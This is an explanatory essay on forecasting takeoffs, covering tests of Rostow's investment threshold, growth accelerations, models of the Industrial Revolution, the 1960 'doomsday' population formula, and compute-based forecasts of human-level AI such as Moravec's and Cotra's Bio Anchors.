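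Among today's rich countries, only Japan qualified, with growth rising from 0.2 per cent a year in 1820–70 to 1.5 per cent in 1870–1913. The rest sped up gradually, and their median growth rose from 0.2 per cent a year before 1820 to 0.8, 1.3, 1.6 and finally 2.8 per cent after 1960.

Among 44 developing countries with data back to at least 1913, he counted five takeoffs: Hong Kong, India, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. As a check, he tried a second rule, which required growth within one percentage point of zero beforehand and above 2 per cent afterwards. This gave six takeoffs: China, Indonesia, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. Hong Kong, India and Singapore dropped out because they had passed through a period of growth at about 1.5 per cent.

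The count of five depends on how the first rule is read. By Easterly's own growth rates, Indonesia went from −0.2 per cent to 2.3 and then 3.0, Vietnam from 0.3 to 3.7, Chile from 0.5 to 3.2, and Egypt from 0.0 to 1.8 and then 2.9. If only the period just before the takeoff must show zero growth, all four meet the rule and the count rises to nine. If every earlier period must show zero growth, all four fail, but so does South Korea, which grew by 0.7 per cent a year in 1870–1913, and the count falls to four. Even on the loosest reading, only about a fifth of the countries took off.

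A statistical method that lets the data choose the dates gave a different list. Easterly applied it to 139 countries and found a single takeoff, in Costa Rica in 1945. When he treated growth statistically indistinguishable from zero as zero, he found takeoffs in Bolivia, Brazil and Cape Verde as well. The lists differ partly because five of the Asian countries have no unbroken annual series that goes back far enough. Still, two sensible definitions of a takeoff produced lists with no country in common, so a forecaster needs to know which kind of takeoff he is forecasting.

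### Investment around the takeoffs

Rostow's rule says that investment should rise steeply as a takeoff begins. Easterly couldn't test this directly, because his investment data start in 1950 and most of the takeoffs fall at about that date. He could only compare the countries that took off with everyone else:

| Country | Rule met | Investment, 1950–75 (% of GDP) | Percentile among all countries | Investment, 1975–2000 (% of GDP) | Aid, 1960–75 (% of national income) |
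|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | first | 43.0 | 100 | 42.4 | 0.5 |
| Hong Kong | first | 30.8 | 86 | 25.2 | 0.1 |
| Thailand | both | 23.6 | 71 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| South Korea | both | 19.0 | 59 | 36.0 | 8.4 |
| Taiwan | second | 14.0 | 46 | 19.9 | 3.8 |
| China | second | 12.8 | 38 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| India | first | 11.0 | 31 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Indonesia | second | 9.2 | 26 | 17.7 | 3.9 |

(The aid figures for South Korea and Taiwan start in 1953. Vietnam is missing because it took off only after 1975.)

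Investment in 1950–75 did not help to predict which countries took off. The table shows why. Rostow's 10 per cent of net income is roughly 15 per cent in gross terms. Four of the eight countries were above that level. But so was about half the world, because Taiwan's 14 per cent put it at the 46th percentile and South Korea's 19 per cent at the 59th. (The conversion is rough. The Penn World Tables, from which the figures come, value investment at international prices, and that tends to lower the share in poor countries.)

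In six of the eight countries, investment was higher after 1975 than before. South Korea's investment share nearly doubled, and the country moved from the middle of the world ranking almost to the top. This happened well after growth had picked up, and Easterly suspected that growth was causing the investment. Rostow's later view, that high investment is at least as much a result of growth as a cause of it, fits these countries better than his ten per cent rule.

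Aid had no clear connection with the takeoffs either. The typical developing country received aid worth 2.8 per cent of its national income, and only South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia on the list received more. None of these three invested an unusually large share of its income, while Singapore, Hong Kong and Thailand invested heavily with almost no aid. No country on the list had high aid and high investment followed by a takeoff.

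### Growth accelerations

Takeoffs as Easterly defines them are so rare that it is hard to learn much from them. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) studies a more common event. It defines a growth acceleration as eight years in which a country's income per person grows by at least 3.5 per cent a year, at least two percentage points faster than before, and ends above its earlier peak. Growth need not start from zero, and it may slow again after the eight years. In Indonesia, a typical case, growth rose from −0.8 per cent a year before 1967 to 5.5 per cent afterwards.

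"Growth Accelerations" (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) identifies 83 accelerations between 1957 and 1992, with at least one in 60 of the roughly 110 countries studied. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, which left output almost 40 per cent higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been. The paper divides the 83 episodes by the 2,998 country-years in which one could have begun, giving each country a 2.8 per cent chance of an acceleration starting in a given year. The chance of at least one starting within ten years is then 1 − 0.972¹⁰, or about 25 per cent.

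The poorest quarter of countries had the highest chance of starting a growth acceleration, at 3.5 per cent a year, and the richest quarter had the lowest, at 2.1 per cent. This counts against the simple poverty-trap model, in which the poorest countries should almost never accelerate. Aid doesn't seem to explain the poor countries' accelerations. Easterly looked at six lasting accelerations that began in the poorest fifth of countries, and only Uganda's, in 1989, coincided with above-average aid.

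Around the start of an acceleration, the ratio of investment to GDP was on average 16 per cent higher than in the previous seven years. A country that had invested 15 per cent of its GDP, for example, would now invest 17.4 per cent. Rostow had expected the share to double. The comparison combines the year before the acceleration, its first year and the year after, so it can't show whether investment rose first. It also covers only countries that accelerated, and a forecaster would need to know how often investment rose by 16 per cent and no acceleration followed.

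Hausmann and colleagues did answer it for three other possible triggers. For each, they calculated what share of accelerations had come with or soon after it, and what share of its occurrences had led to an acceleration:

| Trigger | Accelerations that it preceded or accompanied | Occurrences that led to an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Economic liberalisation | 14.5% | 18.8% |
| Change of political regime | 49.4% | 13.9% |
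| Sharp improvement in export prices relative to import prices | 27.5% | 5.2% |

Even using liberalisation, which has the best figure in the right-hand column, a forecaster would have done about as well by picking dates at random, at least on a simple count. The method counts any acceleration that starts between one year before a liberalisation and five years after it, a span of seven years. The chance of an acceleration starting in any given year is 2.8 per cent, so about 18 per cent of seven-year spans would contain one anyway.

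Regressions that combined the triggers did slightly better. The average predicted chance of an acceleration was only 10.1 per cent in countries that went on to accelerate, compared with 6.6 per cent in all countries. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that most accelerations have country-specific causes, many of them small.

Many accelerations also faded. In the 69 cases with data for roughly another decade, growth stayed above 2 per cent in 37, was positive but slower in 16, and turned negative in 16. Announcing a takeoff after eight years of fast growth would therefore have been wrong in nearly half of these cases. Economic reform made a lasting acceleration more likely, while favourable export prices and financial liberalisation went with accelerations that faded.

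The results depend on the cut-offs. There are 125 accelerations if growth has to last five years, and 37 if it has to last ten. With World Bank data instead of the Penn tables, three-quarters of the episodes that could be compared appeared again, though not always with the same starting date. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the study with updated data and judged its findings about causes fragile, because they changed with the sample and the way he measured the variables. That weakens the case for any particular trigger, including reform, but doesn't make accelerations easier to predict.

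### Replies to the tests

Poverty traps could still exist despite Easterly's findings. His average for the poorest fifth of countries can be well above zero while a few of them are stuck, and Chad may be one of those. He also said that he had tested only the aid agencies' account, in which the poorest countries stagnate for lack of capital until aid rescues them. Economists have proposed other traps. In one, families can't borrow to pay for school, so their children stay unskilled and poor. Falling inequality or rising wages could slowly free a country from that trap without a big push, and a test for sudden takeoffs would miss such a gradual escape.

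The timing also helps the defenders. Sachs took his evidence from the later period, 1985 to 2001, when the poorest fifth hardly grew while other countries grew by 1.3 per cent a year. Easterly replied that 11 of the 28 poorest countries in 1985 had not been in the poorest fifth in 1950, so they had fallen into poverty rather than failed to escape it.

Easterly also thought that bad government explained the slow growth better. The 24 countries with the worst ratings for corruption and democracy in 1984 grew 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest, and once he controlled for government quality, initial poverty had no detectable effect. However, poor countries are much more likely to have bad governments, and Easterly warned that the two effects might not be separable. Government quality would also be a poor forecasting tool because, as Pritchett (2016) observed in *Institutions,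 Growth Accelerations and Growth Collapses*, sudden changes in growth are hard to explain by institutions that change slowly.

The answer that aid was too small is the hardest to refute. If returns are low until a country crosses the threshold, the theory predicts that even decades of aid will produce no growth if the total falls short. The $342 billion in Africa would then not count as a false alarm, because the threshold was never passed. This argument is logically sound, but it protects the theory only because nobody said beforehand how much capital would be enough. Rostow also didn't specify beforehand how large his "minimum quantum" of roads and railways had to be. Without a number, whether a push was big enough can only be judged by whether growth followed.

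Easterly's dating rules miss gradual takeoffs, and Britain is the clearest example. Its growth per person rose from 0.3 per cent a year in 1700–1820 to 1.3 per cent in 1820–70, then slipped to 1.0 per cent. Because growth never jumped from below 0.5 per cent to above 1.5 per cent, the Industrial Revolution does not count as a takeoff under these rules. That makes them too narrow for a history of growth, but reasonable for testing the promises that donors made in 2005. The European Commission spoke of African growth rising from near zero to at least 8 per cent a year, or about 6 per cent per person, within a decade.

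### The chance that a country past the threshold takes off

Suppose a country's investment has just passed some threshold, and a forecaster wants to know how likely an acceleration is in the next ten years. Three numbers are needed. The base rate, b, is the chance for any country, and Hausmann and colleagues put it at about 25 per cent. The hit rate, h, is the share of accelerating countries that had passed the threshold. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of the other countries that had passed it too. The chance is then

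b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

No study above gives h and f for investment, so the values used here, 80 per cent and 40 per cent, are purely illustrative. If 25 out of 100 countries accelerate in a given decade, 20 of them will have passed the threshold, as will 30 of the 75 that don't accelerate. A country above the threshold therefore has a 20 in 50, or 40 per cent, chance of accelerating. The rule catches four out of five accelerations, but most of its predictions of acceleration are wrong because most countries don't accelerate in a given decade.

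The chance depends heavily on what the forecaster predicts. If growth has to last well beyond the first eight years, the chance drops to 23 per cent, because only about 13 countries in 100 will qualify. If the acceleration has to begin next year, the chance is about 5 per cent. Region also matters, because accelerations were more than twice as common in Asia as in Africa. With the same invented hit and false-alarm rates, the chance over ten years would be about 57 per cent for an Asian country and 29 per cent for an African one.

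To be right four times out of five when predicting a take-off, a forecaster with a hit rate of 80 per cent would need a false-alarm rate below 7 per cent. The investment figures for 1950–75 fall far short of this standard. About half of the countries that took off were above Rostow's level, and so were about half of all countries. When the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are equal, learning that a country has passed the threshold doesn't change its probability of taking off, so the forecast should stay at 25 per cent.

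## The Industrial Revolution and the forecast of infinite population in 2026

Countries that took off after 1950 could copy machines and methods from richer ones. Britain had nobody to copy, so a theory of the Industrial Revolution has to explain how growth can speed up from within. It also has to explain why living standards had stagnated for so long. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott 1998, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2002) shows that the real wage in England was about the same in 1264 as in the second half of the eighteenth century.

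Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that any improvement in living standards leads to more people. Better farming feeds more children, each family then has less land, and wages fall back. The reverse happened after the Black Death. Between 1410 and 1510, England's population was about a third below its trend and the real wage was more than 50 per cent above its usual level. The escape from this trap is the largest economic takeoff on record. British output per hour of work was 22 times as high in 1989 as in 1780.

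### When factories become profitable

In Hansen and Prescott's model, people can produce the same good in two ways. Farms need land, labour and capital, while factories need only labour and capital. Both methods improve steadily, for reasons outside the model, but at first factories are so unproductive that nobody builds one. A factory's output is

Y = B·K^θ·N^(1−θ)

K is capital, N is labour, and B is the productivity of factories. θ is the share of costs that goes to capital, which Hansen and Prescott set at 0.4. If a worker costs w and a unit of capital costs r, the cheapest way to spend a budget C is to buy θC/r of capital and (1−θ)C/w of labour. Putting these amounts into the formula and setting Y to 1 gives the cost of one unit of output. The good sells for 1, so factories pay once that cost is below 1, which happens when

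B > (r/θ)^θ · (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

While all production is farming, the right-hand side stays constant, because population growth absorbs every improvement in farming, keeping w and r constant. B keeps rising, so factories must eventually become profitable. Land then no longer limits production, and incomes begin to grow. In the simulation, farming's share of labour and capital falls from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent in about a century.

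This is a genuine level threshold. At the moment of takeoff, technology doesn't have to improve any faster, and people's preferences and government policy don't have to change. The model also gives a formula for the threshold, which Rostow's ten per cent rule lacked.

Someone in 1700 still could not have used this threshold to forecast the switch to factories. They could observe wages and the cost of capital, but not B, the productivity of factories that nobody had built. Suppose they had estimated that factory goods would cost twice their price to make. B grows by about 1.2 per cent a year in the simulation, so they would have forecast the switch for 1758. If the true cost was 2.6 times the price, the switch would come in 1780. If the cost estimate was right but B grew half as fast, it would come in 1816. Hansen and Prescott could choose a growth rate for B only because they had data on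 growth after the Second World War.

They also point out that bad policies can keep B low, and suggest that this may be why England industrialised before China, even though China may have had a larger stock of useful knowledge. If so, a forecaster who ranked countries by their knowledge would have wrongly expected China to industrialise before England.

### When education pays

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, attribute the threshold to family decisions. Parents in their model choose how many children to have and how much to educate them. Schooling adds little when farming methods never change, because children learn all they need by watching their parents, but it becomes valuable when methods change quickly and their parents' knowledge goes out of date.

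For example, suppose raising a child takes 15 per cent of a parent's time, and a little schooling takes another 1.5 per cent. The parent could instead use the schooling time to have 10 per cent more children. Schooling is then worth it only if it raises a child's earning power by more than 10 per cent. The benefit of schooling grows with the pace of technical progress, so parents start to educate their children once that pace exceeds some threshold, which Galor and Weil call ĝ.

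Progress in the model depends on the population's size and education. For thousands of years the population is too small for progress to reach ĝ, nobody goes to school, and extra output only feeds more people. But each increase in population makes progress slightly faster. Once progress passes ĝ, parents pay for schooling, educated workers speed up progress, and faster progress makes more schooling worthwhile. Population growth rises at first, because families can afford more children, and later falls as parents spend more on each child. In England and Wales, people born around 1803 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1. Births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

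Measuring ĝ in advance would have required knowing the value of mass schooling in a society that had never tried it. Even knowing ĝ would not have been enough to forecast the takeoff, because at medium population sizes the model has two stable states, one without education and one with a lot of it. A lucky run of inventions could move an economy from the first to the second early, a possibility Galor and Weil mention but do not pursue. The model therefore gives the largest population that can stay in the trap, but a takeoff could happen well below it.

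A forecaster would also have had to know which input to watch. In Galor and Weil's model it is population, but they note that the takeoff would occur even with a constant population if the return to schooling rose with the level of technology rather than its rate of change. In Hansen and Prescott's model it is the productivity of factories. All three versions can reproduce the broad outline of the same history, so even a forecaster with a perfect census in 1750 could not have learned from it whether population was the input that mattered.

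### Acceleration without a threshold

Michael Kremer's account in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) has no threshold. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas. He also assumes, as Malthus did, that technology determines how many people the land can feed.

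In the second link, a doubling of technology can support eight times as many people at the same income, if output rises with the two-thirds power of labour on a fixed amount of land. R, which stood for research effort in the ideas equation, now stands for population, so each doubling of technology multiplies R by 8 and the growth rate of technology by 2^(3λ−β). With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, progress slowed when research only doubled along with technology, but with Kremer's link the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.41 at each doubling.

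In the simplest version, λ is 1 and β is 0, and the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, whether there are a million people or a billion.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. At the start of that period, there were about 125,000 people, and their number grew by 0.0003 per cent a year. In the year 1, there were 170 million, growing by about 0.06 per cent a year. By 1900, there were 1.6 billion, growing by 0.8 per cent. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population.

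But the data can't rule out a threshold. Kremer found no statistical break at 1800 when he used all the periods, but he could find one when he stopped at 1960. He thought it plausible that research had become more productive around the Industrial Revolution, which would be a step increase on top of the smooth acceleration.

His other test used regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have been the most advanced by 1500, when regular contact resumed, and it was. The Old World was followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people had neither boomerangs nor the means of making fire. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, this order would have had a 1 in 24 chance of occurring. The population of tiny Flinders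 Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea had isolated it.

Kremer also calculated how densely populated each region should have been, after choosing the strength of the feedback so that the Old World came out right:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
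| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model gets Australia and Tasmania roughly right, but its estimate for the Americas is far too low. It also needs a feedback about six times as strong as the one in Kremer's population data. Kremer suggested several reasons for these discrepancies, including poor estimates for 10,000 BC and differences in land quality. A larger landmass probably also has more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on ideas. The comparison supports Kremer's mechanism, but we can't learn much about its strength from four or five regions.

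### Infinite population on a Friday the 13th

Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois had fitted almost the same relationship 33 years before Kremer, without his economics. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the fact that animals compete for food, so their populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Humans can communicate and cooperate. The paper therefore supposed that human population growth speeds up as numbers rise:

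dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k)

N is the number of people, and a and k are constants. The solution is N = K/(T − t)^k, where t is the year, K is another constant, and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and found the values that fitted best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, and the next 8. The date 0.87 of the way through 2026 is Friday, 13 November.

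The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. The paper concluded that people would not starve, because technology had always kept up with population, but would be "squeezed to death".

Kremer assumed that the forecast was a joke, but its equation was a serious fit to the data. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites. The forecast applied only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and the paper argued that people could prevent this by cutting the birth rate to about half. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports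 that the birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level.

Comparing the formula with Kremer's population figures shows what happened:

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Annual growth over next decade, formula | Annual growth over next decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
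| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 3.1% | – |

In 1960 the world's population was above the curve of the doomsday forecast. Growth peaked in that decade at about 2 per cent a year, and in the 1970s it fell slightly below the formula's rate. The population stayed above the curve for roughly another twenty years. According to press accounts it fell below in about 1993, although the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, had it still above in 1994. Someone who checked only the population total would therefore have thought the forecast was doing well long after the relationship behind it had failed.

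After that the gap widened quickly. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020 and 205 billion for the first day of 2026. The actual population on that day was a little over 8 billion, and Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports a United Nations projection that it will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

### How the feedback broke

The formula was based on the assumption that greater prosperity would always mean more people. In a demographic transition, death rates fall first, which speeds up population growth, and then parents have fewer children, which slows it down. In Galor and Weil's model, parents have fewer children because education becomes more valuable. In an earlier paper from 1996, they had pointed to women's higher relative wages, which increase the income lost to time spent on childcare.

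This was already known in 1960. Fertility had peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, and population growth in Western Europe had been slowing since the nineteenth century. The change didn't show in the world total because poorer countries had imported modern medicine, and their populations were growing faster than Europe's ever had. A forecaster who looked at countries separately would have seen that the richest ones no longer followed the rule. Von Foerster and colleagues used only the world total to avoid distortions from migration and local fluctuations.

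The ideas equation shows what the break did to technology. If population grows at a fixed rate n, whatever happens to output, technology eventually settles down to grow at

λn/β

Kremer used this formula, together with the older data, to estimate λ at about 1.2 and β at about 0.6. At these values, population growth of 1 per cent a year gives steady technological growth of 2 per cent a year. If the population stops growing, progress gradually fades. Yet the returns ratio λ/β is 2, well above the value of 1 at which full feedback leads to acceleration. Ideas may still have been as productive as ever, but extra output no longer produced more people to have them. Forecasters of an AI takeoff expect AI systems to take over the role of these extra people. A forecaster who has measured the returns ratio therefore also has to check that progress still adds to research effort.

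Kremer's full model includes a demographic transition. Population can't grow infinitely fast, so technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise. He assumes that people have fewer children above some income, so population growth then declines. That explains the break in the trend, but Kremer wrote in 1993, when the break was already in the data. Someone using the model to forecast it in 1960 would have needed to know the income at which parents worldwide would start having fewer children, which is another threshold that nobody had measured.

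### World output and the limits of old data

Population is no longer a good measure of economic growth, since people can become richer without the population growing. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore fitted a growth equation to world output over many thousands of years. He added random shocks, from mild recessions to pandemics, so his model gives probabilities for many futures instead of a single curve. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2043. At that rate, world output would double in under three years.

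Roodman's random shocks improve on the 1960 paper, whose margin of 5.5 years made no allowance for a future unlike the past. But his probabilities still assume that the equation keeps holding. If part of the feedback stops working, as happened in the 1960s, the outcome can fall well outside the range that ordinary shocks would produce.

The trend of accelerating growth may already have ended. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. He suggests that for most of the last 10,000 years extra output could add to labour, capital and technology, but that after the demographic transition it no longer added to labour. On this view, both the long acceleration and the steady growth since are real. Commenters in a forum discussion of Roodman's blog post *Modeling the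 Human Trajectory* thought that any model of early growth would naturally stop working at some point, as Kremer's had.

The older data are also partly guesswork. No one recorded world output in the year 1000, so economists have to infer it. According to Hanson (2000), the economic historian Brad De Long found that between about 1850 and 1950, world population grew faster when income per person was higher, and he used this relationship to estimate income in earlier centuries from population growth. A model fitted to such a series will partly reflect the assumed link between income and population growth. De Long also found that several estimates of early population largely agreed, but he warned in a text on Equitable Growth's site that this did not make them correct.

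Kremer had a good answer to part of this criticism. Random mistakes in the population figures make acceleration harder to find. If an estimate for one century is too low, growth in the next century looks too high, so the data show a small population with fast growth, the opposite of what he predicted. In addition, the scholars who compiled his main series believed that population rose in steps after major inventions and then levelled off, so they were unlikely to have built a smooth acceleration into their numbers. Three other sets of estimates gave similar results.

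This makes it very likely that growth accelerated over the long run. Forecasting a date for explosive growth requires much more evidence, because the date depends on the exact shape of the curve near its end. The evidence about that shape comes mostly from the last two centuries, when the relationship between population and growth changed.

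## Compute equal to the human brain as the threshold for human-level AI

Von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated a curve to the point where it became infinite. Forecasters of human-level AI have more often chosen a fixed threshold and predicted when a curve would reach it. They estimate how much computation the human brain does, project when computers will do as much at an affordable price, and expect human-level AI at about that time. Unlike Rostow, they have a working example of what they are trying to predict, the human brain. If thinking is a kind of computation, a machine designed as well as the brain would need no more computation than the brain does. Nobody knows how much a machine with a different design would need.

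### Matching the brain's speed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that a computer would need to run 10^14 instructions a second to match the whole brain. He based this on the retina, which detects edges and movement in about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer has to run a billion instructions a second to match the retina. Moravec multiplied that figure by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

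Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He calculated that Deep Blue had a thirtieth of the brain's computing power, which fits his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought this plausible but had no separate measurement of it, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

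In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls a 1974 estimate that the brain performs 10^12 switching operations a second. His 1998 figure is a hundred times higher. Computers doubled in speed every one to two years over the period he studied, so this correction alone makes the predicted date about seven to thirteen years later.

Moravec correctly expected supercomputers to pass the brain's speed within a decade. In 2008 a machine at Los Alamos reached 10^15 calculations a second. No human-level AI followed, but he hadn't predicted it would, because he thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person. He cared more about when a $1,000 machine would be fast enough, and his estimate of the 2020s was a good forecast of hardware. In *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050 as the date when robots with the same computing power would start to rival human intelligence, so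 he evidently didn't expect the hardware to be enough by itself.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the argument to a wider public in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used 10^16 calculations a second as a cautious estimate of the brain's computing power, expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2020, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. He allowed the years in between for developing the software, which he thought engineers would learn to write largely by studying the brain.

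Both men measured speed, which determines how powerful a computer must be to run a mind but not how much computation it takes to produce one. Moravec recognized that learning could need more computing power. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, that would do the learning once and copy the result to every robot, but he didn't estimate the total computation required.

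### Six estimates of training compute

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute developers would need to train a "transformative" model using the methods of 2020. A transformative model is one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, if people ran many copies of it. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, gives six estimates.

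The **lifetime anchor** counts the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 in total. Cotra thought this was far too low for a machine, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime, and because babies may inherit useful knowledge from evolution. She "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the figure by 1,000, to 10^27.

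She then raised it again, to about 10^28, because no one had yet built a transformative model. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, had used about 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million. Companies could have afforded much more, so if a few million dollars were enough, someone would probably have built one. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 and gave less weight to figures up to 10^27.

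Three **neural network anchors** start from the size of the brain and from how much data existing AI models need:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of computations the model performs per second of experience, which Cotra set at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. D is the number of pieces of experience the model has to learn from, and it grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and Cotra put their number at about 3 × 10^14. H, the horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. It is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but could be a year or more for one that has to learn new skills over months.

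Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and divided it into short (up to 1,000 seconds), medium (1,000 seconds to about 12 days) and long (about 12 days to about 32 years) horizons. The median estimates are 10^31 for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for medium and 10^38 for long.

The **genome anchor** uses the same formula with a long horizon, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It gives 3 × 10^33. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. By this method, a model with a tenth of a mouse's brainpower that could learn new video games as people do would have cost about $2 million in 2020, but researchers had tried to build such models and failed.

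The **evolution anchor** is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor resembled a tiny worm, that about 10^21 of them lived at any time, and that each performed 10,000 operations a second. She thought the total, 10^41 operations, was probably more than enough to train human-level AI. On these figures, AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons.

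The evolution anchor may not be an upper bound on the compute needed, though some readers have treated it as one. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* objects that evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, and simulating that world could take far more compute than simulating their brains. Cotra gave a 10 per cent probability that none of her six anchors would be enough.

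The six medians range from 10^28 to 10^41, a factor of ten trillion. Cotra handled this by giving each one a weight. *Grokking bioanchors*, an explanation of the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists the weights as 65 per cent for the three neural network anchors together, 10 per cent each for genome and evolution, and 5 per cent for lifetime. Bio Anchors makes a weaker claim than Rostow's rule because it gives a probability for each level of compute instead of naming one at which AI will take off.

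### From an amount of compute to a date

Cotra used three trends to convert the required compute into a forecast year. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy.

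A simplified calculation illustrates the method. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, so at her rate it would buy 4 × 10^17 in 2025. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run that year gets 4 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 at 2020 efficiency if algorithms have improved fourfold. Falling prices, better algorithms and higher spending then multiply this total by about 2.5 a year. The medium-horizon anchor is 19 million times higher than the 2025 total, so the developer reaches it about 19 years later, around 2044.

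The full model, which includes all the anchors and limits each trend, gave a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described the date when the compute becomes affordable as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, which could come sooner or later.

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. One reason was that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. A more important reason was that she had changed the target. She had originally pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most AI research would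 be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This change lowered her estimate of the compute needed without any new evidence about the brain.

Even 2040 looks late to many forecasters today. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, attributes the late forecast to underestimated growth in effective compute. Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose model for Open Philanthropy extended hers, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their estimates for prices and spending were close. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year while they expected it to grow 1.3-fold.

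Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet measure and directly improve efficiency at training it. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching the 2012 program.

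If the total grows 10.7-fold a year in the simplified example, the developer reaches the medium-horizon anchor in 2032 instead of 2044. Raising the anchor a hundredfold delays the date by only five years at the slower growth rate and two years at the faster one. The date depends more on how fast compute grows than on the exact threshold. Critics mostly attacked the anchors, some of which deserved it. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closest to addressing the growth rate, objecting that the model depended on one or two trends and that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little evidence.

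Astral Codex Ten reports that Epoch AI's growth figures move the forecast to 2030, and treats this as a partial vindication because many forecasters now expect human-level AI at about that time. However, the calculation used Davidson's model, in which AI also speeds up AI research. Agreement with current forecasts is also a weak test, since those forecasts could be wrong. The correction does show that one badly estimated trend can move the date by more than a decade, even if the idea of a compute threshold is sound.

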